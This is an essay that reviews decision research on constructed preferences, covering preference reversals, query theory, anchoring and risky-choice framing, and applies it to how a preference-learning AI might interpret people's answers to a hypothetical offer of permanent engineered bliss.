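# Constructed preferences and framing effects when people are offered engineered bliss

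## The offer of engineered bliss and the idea of a preference

Engineered bliss is a lasting state of intense well-being, produced by technology and assumed to do the person no harm. Nobody can supply it today. Philosophers use offers of this kind to ask whether people want anything besides good experiences, and the question will become practical if an AI system can ever make a real offer.

Suppose a system can give people safe, permanent bliss, and it asks a woman whether she wants it. She says no. Her neighbour gets the same offer and says yes. It is right to leave the woman alone and give the neighbour what he asked for if their answers show what they want. But psychologists and economists have spent more than fifty years studying cases in which people's answers depend on something else, such as the wording of the question, the other options offered, or whether they had to choose or name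 a price.

Economic theory starts by assuming that each person has a ranking of everything they could have and chooses the highest-ranked option on offer. The ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is also transitive, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z. On this view, the neighbour ranked permanent bliss above his present life before anyone asked him, and his yes reveals that ranking. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first published in 1980, describes the belief in such ready-made opinions as an "article of faith" among people who study values. Those who hold this belief treat methods of asking as neutral tools.

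If the ranking exists before the question, how the question is asked should not change the answer. Researchers can test this requirement, which has two parts.

Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who did most to show that people violate this requirement, treat two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would agree, on reflection, that they describe the same problem. One of their experiments asked 150 people to make two decisions at once. In one decision, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The two unpopular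 ones give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better whether the person wins or loses. Everyone who saw the combined options picked the better combination, but 73% of those who saw the two decisions separately picked the worse one.

Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking what someone prefers, such as choosing, pricing and rating, give the same ranking. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) illustrates it with weighing. A person can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on either side of a pan balance or by weighing each one separately on a sliding scale. Both methods give the same order, and if they didn't, people wouldn't trust them as measurements of weight.

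Economists can drop some assumptions and still have a theory of rational choice. Several theorists dropped transitivity, for example, after experiments contradicted it. Tversky and Kahneman argue that economists cannot do the same with invariance, because people accept it as binding as soon as they see that it applies, but violate it when they do not see this.

### The preference reversal of 1971

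The best-known failure of procedure invariance comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They built pairs of bets in which one bet gave a likely small win and the other an unlikely large one. The first pair was:

- **Likely bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. The average payoff is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
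- **Big bet:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. The average payoff is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates looked at pairs like this one and said which bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each if they owned it. A man with a settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet he chose. Across the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed, the men picked the likely bet about half the time, and then most of them priced the other one higher. Of the 173 men, 127 did this in every pair in which they had picked the likely bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 men never made it. The men rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), so these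 were not near-ties.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by how people set prices. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss. The likely bet starts at $4 and needs hardly any adjustment. The big bet starts at $16 and should come down by about $12, but people adjust too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number, so they give the odds more weight.

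The inconsistency can cost money. A man might prefer to play the likely bet but price it at $3.80 and the big bet at $7. An experimenter who owns both bets could sell him the big one for $7, swap it for the likely one, and buy that back for $3.80. The experimenter would then own both bets again, have gained $3.20, and be able to repeat the cycle. In a later experiment with 14 men and real payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the men and explained this game to those who had reversed and would not change their answers. Six revised an answer after a little persuasion, three only after hearing about the game, and two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their feelings. One participant said that his assessment of the big bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

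Economists suspected that the reversals were an artefact of the laboratory. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible faults and ran a study designed to remove them, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them when they repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, as reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. For one pair of bets, 87% of the people who chose the bet with the better chance of winning set a higher selling price on the bet with the larger prize. According to Slovic, two teams did eventually eliminate the effect in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A person deciding about permanent bliss can't get that kind of training, because the decision comes only once and accepting leaves no further trials to learn from.

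A reversal could also come from a circular ranking, even if neither way of asking is at fault. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two causes by having participants also compare each bet with a fixed sum of cash. Circular rankings accounted for only 10% of the reversals. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and the largest single source was overpricing of the big bet.

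### Three views of an answer

In 1995 Slovic concluded from results like these that people often construct their preferences, meaning that they form them while answering a question or making a choice, using whatever method suits the task. In the older theory, people recall their preferences from a settled ranking, or "master list". Slovic expects people to construct preferences above all when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers or surgical treatments.

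Slovic uses a comparison from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler to describe three ways an answer can relate to a preference. In it, three baseball umpires explain how they call pitches. The first calls them as they are. On this view, people know their values as they know the multiplication table, and an answer reports an existing preference. The second calls them as he sees them. On this view, values exist, much as body temperature does, but people perceive them imperfectly, so an answer is a noisy report. The third says that the pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them. On this view, people have no preference before the question and form one by answering it.

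Each view implies a different way of handling the woman's no. If it is an exact report of her preference, asking once is enough. If it is a noisy report, the AI should ask her several times and go by the majority, much as one averages repeated thermometer readings. If she formed the preference while answering, repetition does not help in the same way, because she had no earlier preference for her answers to approximate. Asking again in the same words may only lead her to construct the same preference, and asking in other words may lead her to construct a different one.

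*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) offers a strong recent defence of the noisy-report view, showing that a gap between choices and prices can arise even when everyone's preferences are perfectly stable. Suppose someone truly values a lottery at $16 and could have a sure $14 instead. If her choices are noisier than her prices, she might still take the sure $14 in 40 tries out of 100 while pricing the lottery below $14 in only 10. She would seem more cautious when choosing than when pricing, even though her preference stayed the same and only the amount of noise differed.

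When O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two newer datasets, 70 to 80% showed the usual extra caution in choice. Yet 80 to 90% were statistically compatible with stable preferences plus noise. Lichtenstein and Slovic had tested a noise-only explanation in 1971 and rejected it. Even the version of that explanation closest to their data predicted that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but one kind made up 42.5% of responses and the other 3.1%. However, their test assumed that all participants had the same error rates, whereas the newer model, in its loosest form, lets noise differ from person to person.

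O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves report limits to the defence. The newer datasets contain choices and prices from the same people, which permits a sharper test. Using that test, and assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groupings of the data. People looked more cautious when choosing in about half the groupings and when pricing in the other half. A rejection may also mean that the assumptions about noise were wrong. Other recent experiments are harder to explain by noise alone. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), most people chose the low-risk lottery, but the high-risk one got the higher valuation on average, and the same pattern appeared with early and late payments. Noise models that tie the majority's choice to the median price cannot produce that result.

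All of this evidence concerns small sums of money, which adults have a lifetime of practice handling, so it would be odd if people had a more settled ranking for permanent bliss than for a $4 bet. The construction view is therefore the safer starting assumption for the offer, though it does not make the woman's answer arbitrary. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must build specific preferences from more basic values. The woman may have cared about her children, her work and her own happiness for decades, but she may never have formed a view on how those weigh against endless bliss, and the question can influence how she weighs them.

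### The AI that learns and the presenter who asks

A preference-learning AI infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words and acts on the inference. The dominant method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks. Developers then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its responses highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that this method assumes that each person has a preference about the responses, that the comparison task captures it, and that pooling the marks cancels out disagreement. They think these assumptions are reasonable when one response is plainly better. In novel scenarios, they expect people to construct judgments on the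 spot, which give some evidence of the considerations a person cares about but do not carry over cleanly to other contexts.

Permanent bliss is extremely novel. A system that recommends films can use records of what a person finished, abandoned or rewatched, but nobody has ever accepted engineered bliss, so no such records exist for it. The system would have to extrapolate from how people behave toward pleasures that end, require some sacrifice and leave the rest of life in place, or from what people say about hypothetical cases such as Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experiences they want while cutting contact with reality. Waiting for the first people to accept would help less than it seems. They would presumably report being glad, but the bliss would already have altered them, and whoever makes the offer has to respect the wishes of the person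 who has not yet accepted.

With so little behaviour to go on, the system depends heavily on the answer to its own question, and the question has an author. The presenter is whoever decides the wording, default, alternatives and timing of an offer. Each decision creates a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that can change the answer but should not matter to what the person prefers. A framing effect is a difference in choices that a difference in frame causes. Four kinds of frame matter most for the offer of bliss:

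- The words. "Lasting happiness" and "a permanent change to your brain" can describe one procedure.
- The default, which is the option a person gets by doing nothing. The procedure may go ahead unless the woman objects, or only if she asks for it.
- The comparison set, meaning the options shown together with the one she is judging. She may weigh bliss against her life as it is, or against a milder or reversible version as well.
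- The form of the question. She may have to say yes or no, rate the offer from 1 to 10, or name the sum that she would give up for it.

People who collect human feedback for AI already treat some of these as design choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes interfaces that steer people toward expressing the preferences an algorithm assumes they have. In its experiments, changing only the elicitation question could shift the preferences people expressed, though the size of the effect depended on the task and on the preference model the researchers had in mind. They wanted to train better systems, and for that purpose the shift was an improvement. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, see a wider problem, since most work on aligning AI with human preferences treats those preferences as fixed targets outside the system, while decades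 of decision research suggest that eliciting a preference helps to form it. When the AI that offers bliss also learns from the replies, the woman's no becomes data about both her and the question the AI asked.

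## How people form an answer about something they have never had

The woman who turned down permanent bliss had never felt it, so she could not answer by remembering how much she liked it. She had to build an answer by combining other memories. Psychologists have several accounts of how people do this, and they have measured how much an accident at the start, such as which thought came first or which number someone mentioned, can change the final answer.

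### Which reasons come to mind first

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007 to explain the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more money for an object one owns than one would pay to get it. They attributed the effect to the order of people's thoughts, whereas the usual explanation is that giving up a possession feels like a loss. In query theory, a person who has to name a price silently asks herself questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why would I rather have the money?" She thinks of more reasons in response to the earlier questions, because her attention is limited and the reasons she has already recalled make it harder to recall others.

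To test whether the order of people's thoughts affects the prices they set, researchers had people list their thoughts while pricing an object such as a mug, then scored the order of each list. They took the median position of the thoughts against having the mug, subtracted the median position of the thoughts in favour, doubled the result and divided it by the number of thoughts. Someone who lists two good points and then two bad ones has median positions of 1.5 and 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1. Listing the bad points first gives −1. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both groups tended to start with the good points, sellers much more so. The researchers then reversed the natural order, for example by telling sellers to think of the drawbacks first. The gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared, although the sellers still owned what they were pricing.

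Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, illustrate the blocking with someone who has just moved house. She is about to recall her new phone number when a clerk reads out the old one, and she can no longer recall the new one. Reasons compete in the same way. In the 1980s the marketing researcher Stephen Hoch asked people why they would and wouldn't buy a product, varying which question came first. The first question produced more reasons. People who began with reasons to buy were also more likely to predict that they would buy, even though everyone had answered both questions. When Hoch put some time between the lists and the prediction, the blocking wore off and the second list counted for more.

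The woman considering bliss knows reasons for and against it. She may recall fewer of the things she would miss if the question makes her think first of never being miserable again, and more of them if it starts from her present life.

Some economists doubt that the endowment effect shows anything about how people value possessions. In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some people coffee mugs and offered to exchange them for something else, and the trades people made depended on what they had started with. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, attribute such patterns to the experimenters' procedures and deny that they are evidence of loss aversion, the idea that losses weigh more than equal gains. Query theory is compatible with this objection, because a change in procedure that changes what people think of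 first should also change the prices they set. Still, the objection is a reason not to expect the effect to be the same size everywhere.

### Preferences as memory

Weber and Johnson extend the idea beyond the order of questions, in an account they call preferences-as-memory. Economists usually draw a preference as a smooth curve that gives every amount of a good an exact value and stays the same from day to day. Weber and Johnson argue that if people get their preferences by searching memory, those preferences will behave like other memories. They will depend on what people have recently had in mind, how they have organised what they know, and whether anyone has asked them before.

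Weber and Johnson's evidence on recent exposure includes a study in a supermarket that played French and German music on alternate days. French wine sold better on the French days and German wine on the German days, and most customers denied that the music had affected them. In another experiment, people who had seen a web page with a cloud background were more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. This part of their account needs caution because they also cite a 1996 experiment in which people walked more slowly after working with words about old age, a result that later teams failed to reproduce.

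Asking someone a question can also change her later behaviour. Weber and Johnson report that people who were asked once whether they intended to buy a personal computer bought about a third more of them over the following months. Students asked before an election whether they would vote were more likely to vote, even though they did not remember the question. If an AI asks the woman in spring whether she could ever imagine accepting bliss, the question may therefore help change her answer in autumn without either of them knowing.

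People also remember more about some things than others. Most can name the price of a can of cola within a few seconds but struggle to name something that costs $2.95. In Weber and Johnson's pricing experiments, participants said a great deal about the mug and almost never mentioned what else they could do with the money. Similarly, the woman knows her present life in detail but can imagine permanent bliss only from memories of other things, perhaps a good holiday, a film about drugs, or a childhood picture of heaven. People more easily recall things that match their mood, so on a bad day she would compare the same bliss with a bleaker view of her life.

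### Choosing a way to decide

Once the woman has thought of her reasons, she still has to turn them into a yes or no. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued in work from the early 1990s that people choose among several strategies to suit the task, balancing accuracy against effort. People with time and few options might weigh every advantage and drawback and add them up. Under pressure, or with many options, they might consider only the feature they care about most, or reject any option that fails a minimum requirement.

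These strategies can give opposite answers to the same offer, even when the person's values stay the same. Suppose the woman cares very much about relief from suffering, a lot about looking after her children, and somewhat about finishing her work. If she adds everything up, enough bliss can outweigh the rest and she says yes. If she looks only at relief from suffering, she also says yes. If she starts by rejecting any option that would stop her looking after her children, she says no, however much bliss is offered. If Payne, Bettman and Johnson are right, her strategy depends partly on how much time she has and how many things she has to compare, both of which the presenter decides.

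### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

A person's answers can be perfectly consistent with one another and still depend on an arbitrary starting point, which is harder to spot than inconsistency. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed how this can happen. The experiments mainly used an unpleasant, high-pitched scream played through headphones. The noise has no market price, people can sample it before pricing it, and repetition hardly changes how annoying it is.

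In the main experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) heard 30 seconds of the noise. The experimenters asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. A number that a person considers before naming her own is called an anchor. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, and did this three times. After each answer, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the person's figure, she heard the noise and earned the computer's price. If it was lower, she did neither. Her figure decided only whether the deal went ahead, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

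People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40, and those with no anchor asked for about 44. Every group asked for more when the noise was longer. The averages for the three durations were 28, 49 and 66 cents, and the ratios between these prices were much the same whatever the anchor. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people respond sensibly to differences but from a starting level that could easily have been different.

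One explanation is that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If asked whether she would buy the average bottle for $25, she could say yes or no. If she happens to say yes, she will then value the rare bottle at more than $25, because she remembers her first answer and keeps later ones consistent with it.

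The other experiments in the series tested ways out of this explanation:

- **Perhaps the anchor seemed informative.** Ninety people turned the first three digits of their social security number, the identification number that the US government issues, into a price, so that 678 became $6.78. The noises lasted ten times as long. People with numbers above the median still asked for more, $5.76 against $3.55.
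- **Perhaps the latest number matters most.** Forty-four people met three anchors with three different noises, in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents or the reverse. For the third noise, those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, although the anchor they had just seen pointed the other way.
- **Perhaps the effect is confined to money.** Fifty-nine people at Berkeley chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink. Those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162.

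The order of the questions also affected the prices people gave. In the social security experiment, people asked for $5.16 for the 600-second noise if they priced it first, and $7.15 if they worked up to it from shorter noises.

The anchor did not significantly affect how people ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, or whether they preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. In a separate experiment, 55 business students priced real products after considering the last two digits of their social security number as a price. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, so they knew which they liked better even though they did not know how much either was worth.

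The size of these effects is less certain. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the main noise experiment as closely as they could with 116 students in Bologna. The table compares their result with those of the original noise experiments.

| Experiment | Anchors | Average price, low anchor | Average price, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, main experiment | 10¢ and 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
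| Ariely and colleagues, longer noises | Social security number below or above the median | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| Ariely and colleagues, auction | 10¢ and $1 | 43¢ | $1.30 |
| Ariely and colleagues, first of three noises | 10¢ and 90¢ | 34¢ | 73¢ |
| Maniadis and colleagues | 10¢ and 50¢ | 20¢ | 25¢ |

The high anchor raised prices by about 29% in Bologna, compared with 50% in the original study, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 29% figure depends on counting every price above $1 as $1.01, as the original analysis did. Without that step, the average price was 27.9 cents after the low anchor and 27.8 cents after the high one.

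Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, called this a misdiagnosed failure to replicate and argued that the Bologna results were entirely consistent with the original. The statistics allow that reading, because the plausible ranges for the two effects overlap, as Maniadis and colleagues acknowledge. The effect divided by the spread of people's answers was 0.26 in Bologna, with a range from −0.19 to 0.71, and about 0.94 in the original, with a range from 0.50 to 1.38. The Bologna students also asked for about half as much as the original participants in every condition, so a low anchor had less room to lower their prices. The original data are lost, so reanalysing them cannot settle the matter.

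The Bologna experiment cannot distinguish a modest effect from none. But the evidence that anchors move valuations goes beyond the noise experiments, since other researchers had already found the effect with lotteries and with payments for public goods. The direction of the effect looks credible, but its size is doubtful, and the tripled prices in the auction are not a reliable guide to how far an anchor would move an answer about bliss.

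Both the coherent and the arbitrary parts of such answers matter for a preference-learning AI. Suppose the AI asks the woman how many years of ordinary life she would give up for one year of bliss, then for five, then for twenty. Her answers will probably rise smoothly and look like a measurement. The AI could trust them to show that she values more bliss above less, but not trust the size of the numbers, which may depend a good deal on the first number it mentioned.

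### What experience adds

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, think that the construction view describes newcomers and the economists' view describes people with experience. A man expecting his first child notices that some strollers are heavy and can't tell whether that is good, because a heavy stroller might be more stable and a light one easier to steer. A mother who has owned a heavy stroller knows that she wants a light one. She has lived with the result of a choice, made the choice herself, and put effort into weighing one feature against another. Hoeffler and Ariely tried to find out which of these matters.

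Hoeffler and Ariely again used unpleasant noises, this time varying in loudness, length and the number of points earned by listening, which determined most of the pay. In one experiment, 84 students began in one of four groups. The first read descriptions of the noises, and the second read the descriptions and heard the noises. The third chose between pairs in which one noise was clearly the worse option, and the fourth chose between pairs that required a trade-off, such as more points for a louder noise. All the students then made 45 difficult choices between new noises, hearing the one they picked each time, and rated all the noises at the end. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had picked a noise that she later rated below the one she had turned down.

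Violations fell as the students went on. Among those who had heard the noises but made no choices in the first stage, violations fell from 35% of choices in the first block to 21% in the last. Only the group that had started with hard trade-offs showed no significant trend. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that its members had already settled their preferences in the first stage. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups they compared.

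Hoeffler and Ariely found that students who began with easy choices were more confident in their later preferences than students who began with hard ones, but no more consistent. They suggest that the students who began with easy choices mistook the simplicity of the task for knowledge of their own tastes. An offer of lasting happiness with no harm and no stated drawbacks also looks like an easy choice, so someone who accepts it without hesitation may be certain for the same reason.

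Practice helped with more ordinary goods too. When 39 students chose between microwave ovens twelve times, violations fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. The students also decided faster and became more certain how much weight to give to price, capacity and power. They never used the ovens, so choosing alone can produce some stability.

Other research suggests that choosing temporarily distorts preferences. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked students to rate features of a job, such as a private office or a 35-minute commute, before they saw any job offers. The students then chose between two offers designed to be about equally attractive, one with better pay and more vacation and the other with a shorter commute and a private office. When they rated the features again right after choosing, they rated the good points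 of the chosen job more highly and its drawbacks as less serious. Simon and colleagues think this process makes a close decision possible by widening the gap between the options until one is clearly ahead.

In the first experiment, with 28 students, the desirability ratings had returned to their original level a week later. In the second, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, Simon and colleagues checked again within about 15 minutes. For the second pair, the average lean toward the chosen job was 0.84 points before the choice, 1.56 just after it, and 1.01 ten minutes later. Three of the four groups had returned to roughly where they began. The fourth group, which had chosen the higher salary in the first pair, had not, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation.

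The fading was also less complete than the paper's summary suggests. Students' importance ratings for the features on which their chosen job was worse had fallen from 5.7 to about 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8. A week later, they had risen only to 4.75.

The shifts in these experiments amplified leanings that people already had and did not reverse them. If the same holds for bliss, the woman's no probably started as a mild reluctance that hardened as she answered, and the neighbour's yes as a mild attraction that grew in the same way. Simon and colleagues point out that people act when the chosen option looks best, and may regret it when the extra attraction fades. Someone who overpays for a coat can realise it within a week. Permanent bliss would begin before the neighbour's extra attraction faded, and would leave him unable to feel regret. The woman could still change her mind if her extra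 reluctance faded.

### Discovered preferences and an offer that comes once

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the main alternative to the construction view, the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to take care before their choices reflect them. On this view, beginners' inconsistent answers are errors, and we can learn little about what people want from experiments on beginners.

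Several of the results above fit this hypothesis. People became more consistent with practice in both of Hoeffler and Ariely's repeated-choice experiments, and market experiments with repetition and feedback have eliminated preference reversals. But Ariely and colleagues also expect consistency, since people who remember their earlier answers will try to match them. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare people who started from different arbitrary anchors. The groups' prices should converge if practice uncovers a real preference, but settle near their separate anchors if people are only matching their earlier answers.

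Ariely and colleagues ran this comparison in an auction. Groups of six to eight people considered either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds, bids within a group moved closer together in seven of the eight groups, but the groups that had started low and those that had started high did not move closer to each other. Prices did not converge over the nine rounds of the main noise experiment either. A supporter of Plott can reply that 25 minutes is very little practice, and the small effect in Bologna gives some reason to doubt that there was much of a gap to close, so the question remains open for inexpensive, repeatable experiences.

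People can't learn to choose permanent bliss well through practice or feedback, because nobody who accepts will choose again. Someone who refuses may get another offer, but learns nothing about bliss by refusing. Errors would not average out over repeated offers, because only a yes ends the series. If someone who would rather refuse had a 5% chance of accepting by mistake each time, independently of their other answers, they would have a 64% chance of accepting within twenty offers.

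A temporary sample of bliss would teach a person something about the feeling but nothing about having it permanently. Even knowing the feeling might not tell her much about whether she wants it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report cases in which people who had sampled an experience still had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad. Bliss would presumably feel good, but whether it is good to have permanently is a different judgment. A sample could also change the taste it was meant to reveal. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish learning what one likes from acquiring a taste, as beer drinkers do when they start with sweet, light beers and come to prefer bitter ones. If a woman asked for more after a week of bliss, her request would not show whether she had discovered an old preference or acquired a new one.

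She could still practise the trade-offs by having an AI ask her to weigh bliss against her children, her work and her friendships in many combinations. Hoeffler and Ariely's results suggest that she would become more consistent, but Ariely and colleagues' results suggest that she might become consistent around whichever comparison came first. She could also wait. Most of the shifts that Simon and colleagues measured had faded after a week, but their students were imagining a choice between two jobs with nothing at stake, and Simon and colleagues expect longer-lasting changes in preferences when people meet something new.

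## Choosing the words of the offer

Anyone who offers the woman permanent bliss has to choose words to describe it. Psychologists have measured how much wording affects people's choices, mostly by describing the same options to two groups in different terms.

### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes:

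- **Program A** would save 200 people.
- **Program B** had a one-third chance of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Program A was the choice of 72%. Another 155 students read the same story with these programmes:

- **Program C** would lead to 400 deaths.
- **Program D** had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

Only 22% chose Program C, although its 400 deaths among 600 people are the same outcome as Program A's 200 survivors. Each student saw only one version, but the gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half of such students would choose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

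They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people value uncertain outcomes. On this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a starting point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while people who read "die" tend to start from 600 living people and count deaths as losses.

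A version of the theory from 1992 puts numbers on this, with the value of a gain of size x as x to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 0.38 times as much as saving all 600, because (200/600)^0.88 = 0.38. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 0.33 times as much, so the sure programme wins. Losses follow the same curve, multiplied by 2.25 to allow for loss aversion. The certain death of 400 people feels 0.70 times as bad as the death of 600, because (400/600)^0.88 = 0.70, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels only 0.67 times as bad. The gamble wins. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves alone.)

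If bliss is safe and certain to work, the offer has a similar structure, with bliss as the sure option and an ordinary life as the gamble, because it may go well or badly. Prospect theory predicts that the woman will lean toward bliss if she thinks of it as a certain gain, and toward an ordinary life if she thinks of bliss as the certain loss of the life she has. This extrapolates from a story about an epidemic, but her preference could shift in this way if only her starting point changed and her values stayed the same.

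### How large the effect is

Later experiments confirm the reversal but usually find a smaller one. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) summarizes the evidence using d, the gap between two groups divided by the spread in people's answers. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, pooled more than 200 results from about 30,000 people and found a d of 0.31 for choices involving risk. A larger analysis in 2018 found 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Such corrections normally shrink an effect, so Kühberger takes the rise as a sign that publication bias does not explain the effect.

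*Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes the Many Labs project, which retested 13 psychology findings in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. For the disease problem, the project found a d of 0.60, which Kühberger equates to raising the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%. The largest test took place in spring 2020, during a real outbreak like the one in the problem. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a d of 0.69. The raw percentages are in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*. *Online panels in social science research* adds results from two pools of paid online participants, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Prime Panels.

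| Source | Chose the sure option, "saved" wording | Chose the sure option, "die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Kühberger's pooled results from over 40 similar studies, 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Mechanical Turk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 33 |
| Prime Panels, attentive participants | 63.7% | 37.1% | 27 |
| COVIDiSTRESS survey, 2020 | 66.2% | 36.5% | 30 |

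The original gap of 50 points looks like an overestimate, and a gap of 20 to 35 is more typical. DeKay and colleagues, whose work Kühberger reviews, systematically varied the story by replacing human lives with money, animals or crops, changing the probabilities, and making one option better than the other on average. The gap appeared in almost all of these versions and averaged about 26 points.

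It is hard to predict who will be affected by the wording. Kühberger finds no consistent link between the size of the effect and people's style of thinking, and little link with their skill with numbers, although experiments that forced people to deliberate found smaller effects. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the disease problem before, but this did not change the size of the effect. In the 2020 survey, people who recognised the problem did show a smaller effect. Rachev and colleagues also found that people who reported more stress, or more worry about the coronavirus, were slightly more sensitive to the wording. People in distress have the most to gain from engineered bliss, so the wording may matter a little more for those most interested in the offer.

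Stating both halves of the sure outcome does seem to remove the effect. The standard question gives only one half, either the 200 people who live or the 400 who die, but it gives both sides of the gamble. When James Druckman told people that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", the framing effect disappeared, and Kühberger and his colleagues got the same result. It isn't clear whether people needed both words, "saved" and "die", or both numbers. Either way, a presenter who tells the woman what she would gain should also tell her what would end, in the same sentence if possible.

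### Survival, mortality and other single facts

Wording also matters in choices that aren't gambles. People are more likely to accept a treatment for a serious disease if their doctor tells them that 80% of patients survive for five years than if the doctor tells them that 20% die within five years. They also prefer beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". Psychologists call this attribute framing, because the presenter describes one attribute of one option in either favourable or unfavourable terms.

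Leong (2017) describes a query theory explanation in which someone who reads "lean" thinks of the beef's good points before its bad ones and ends up with more good points overall.

The size of attribute framing effects is less certain than the size of the effect in the disease problem. Kühberger knew of no meta-analysis of attribute framing as a whole, only one of 25 studies about food. In that one, favourable wording improved people's attitudes a good deal (d = 0.82) but hardly changed their intentions (d = 0.05). A review of 24 randomised trials of cancer messages found that stressing losses somewhat improved screening in the short run but did not change attitudes or intentions. Rachev and colleagues found no link between people's sensitivity to the wording of the disease problem and whether they reported following safety guidelines.

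These results suggest that wording changes what people say more easily than what they do. This is less reassuring for bliss than for beef, because if the system acts on the woman's reply, she chooses bliss by saying yes.

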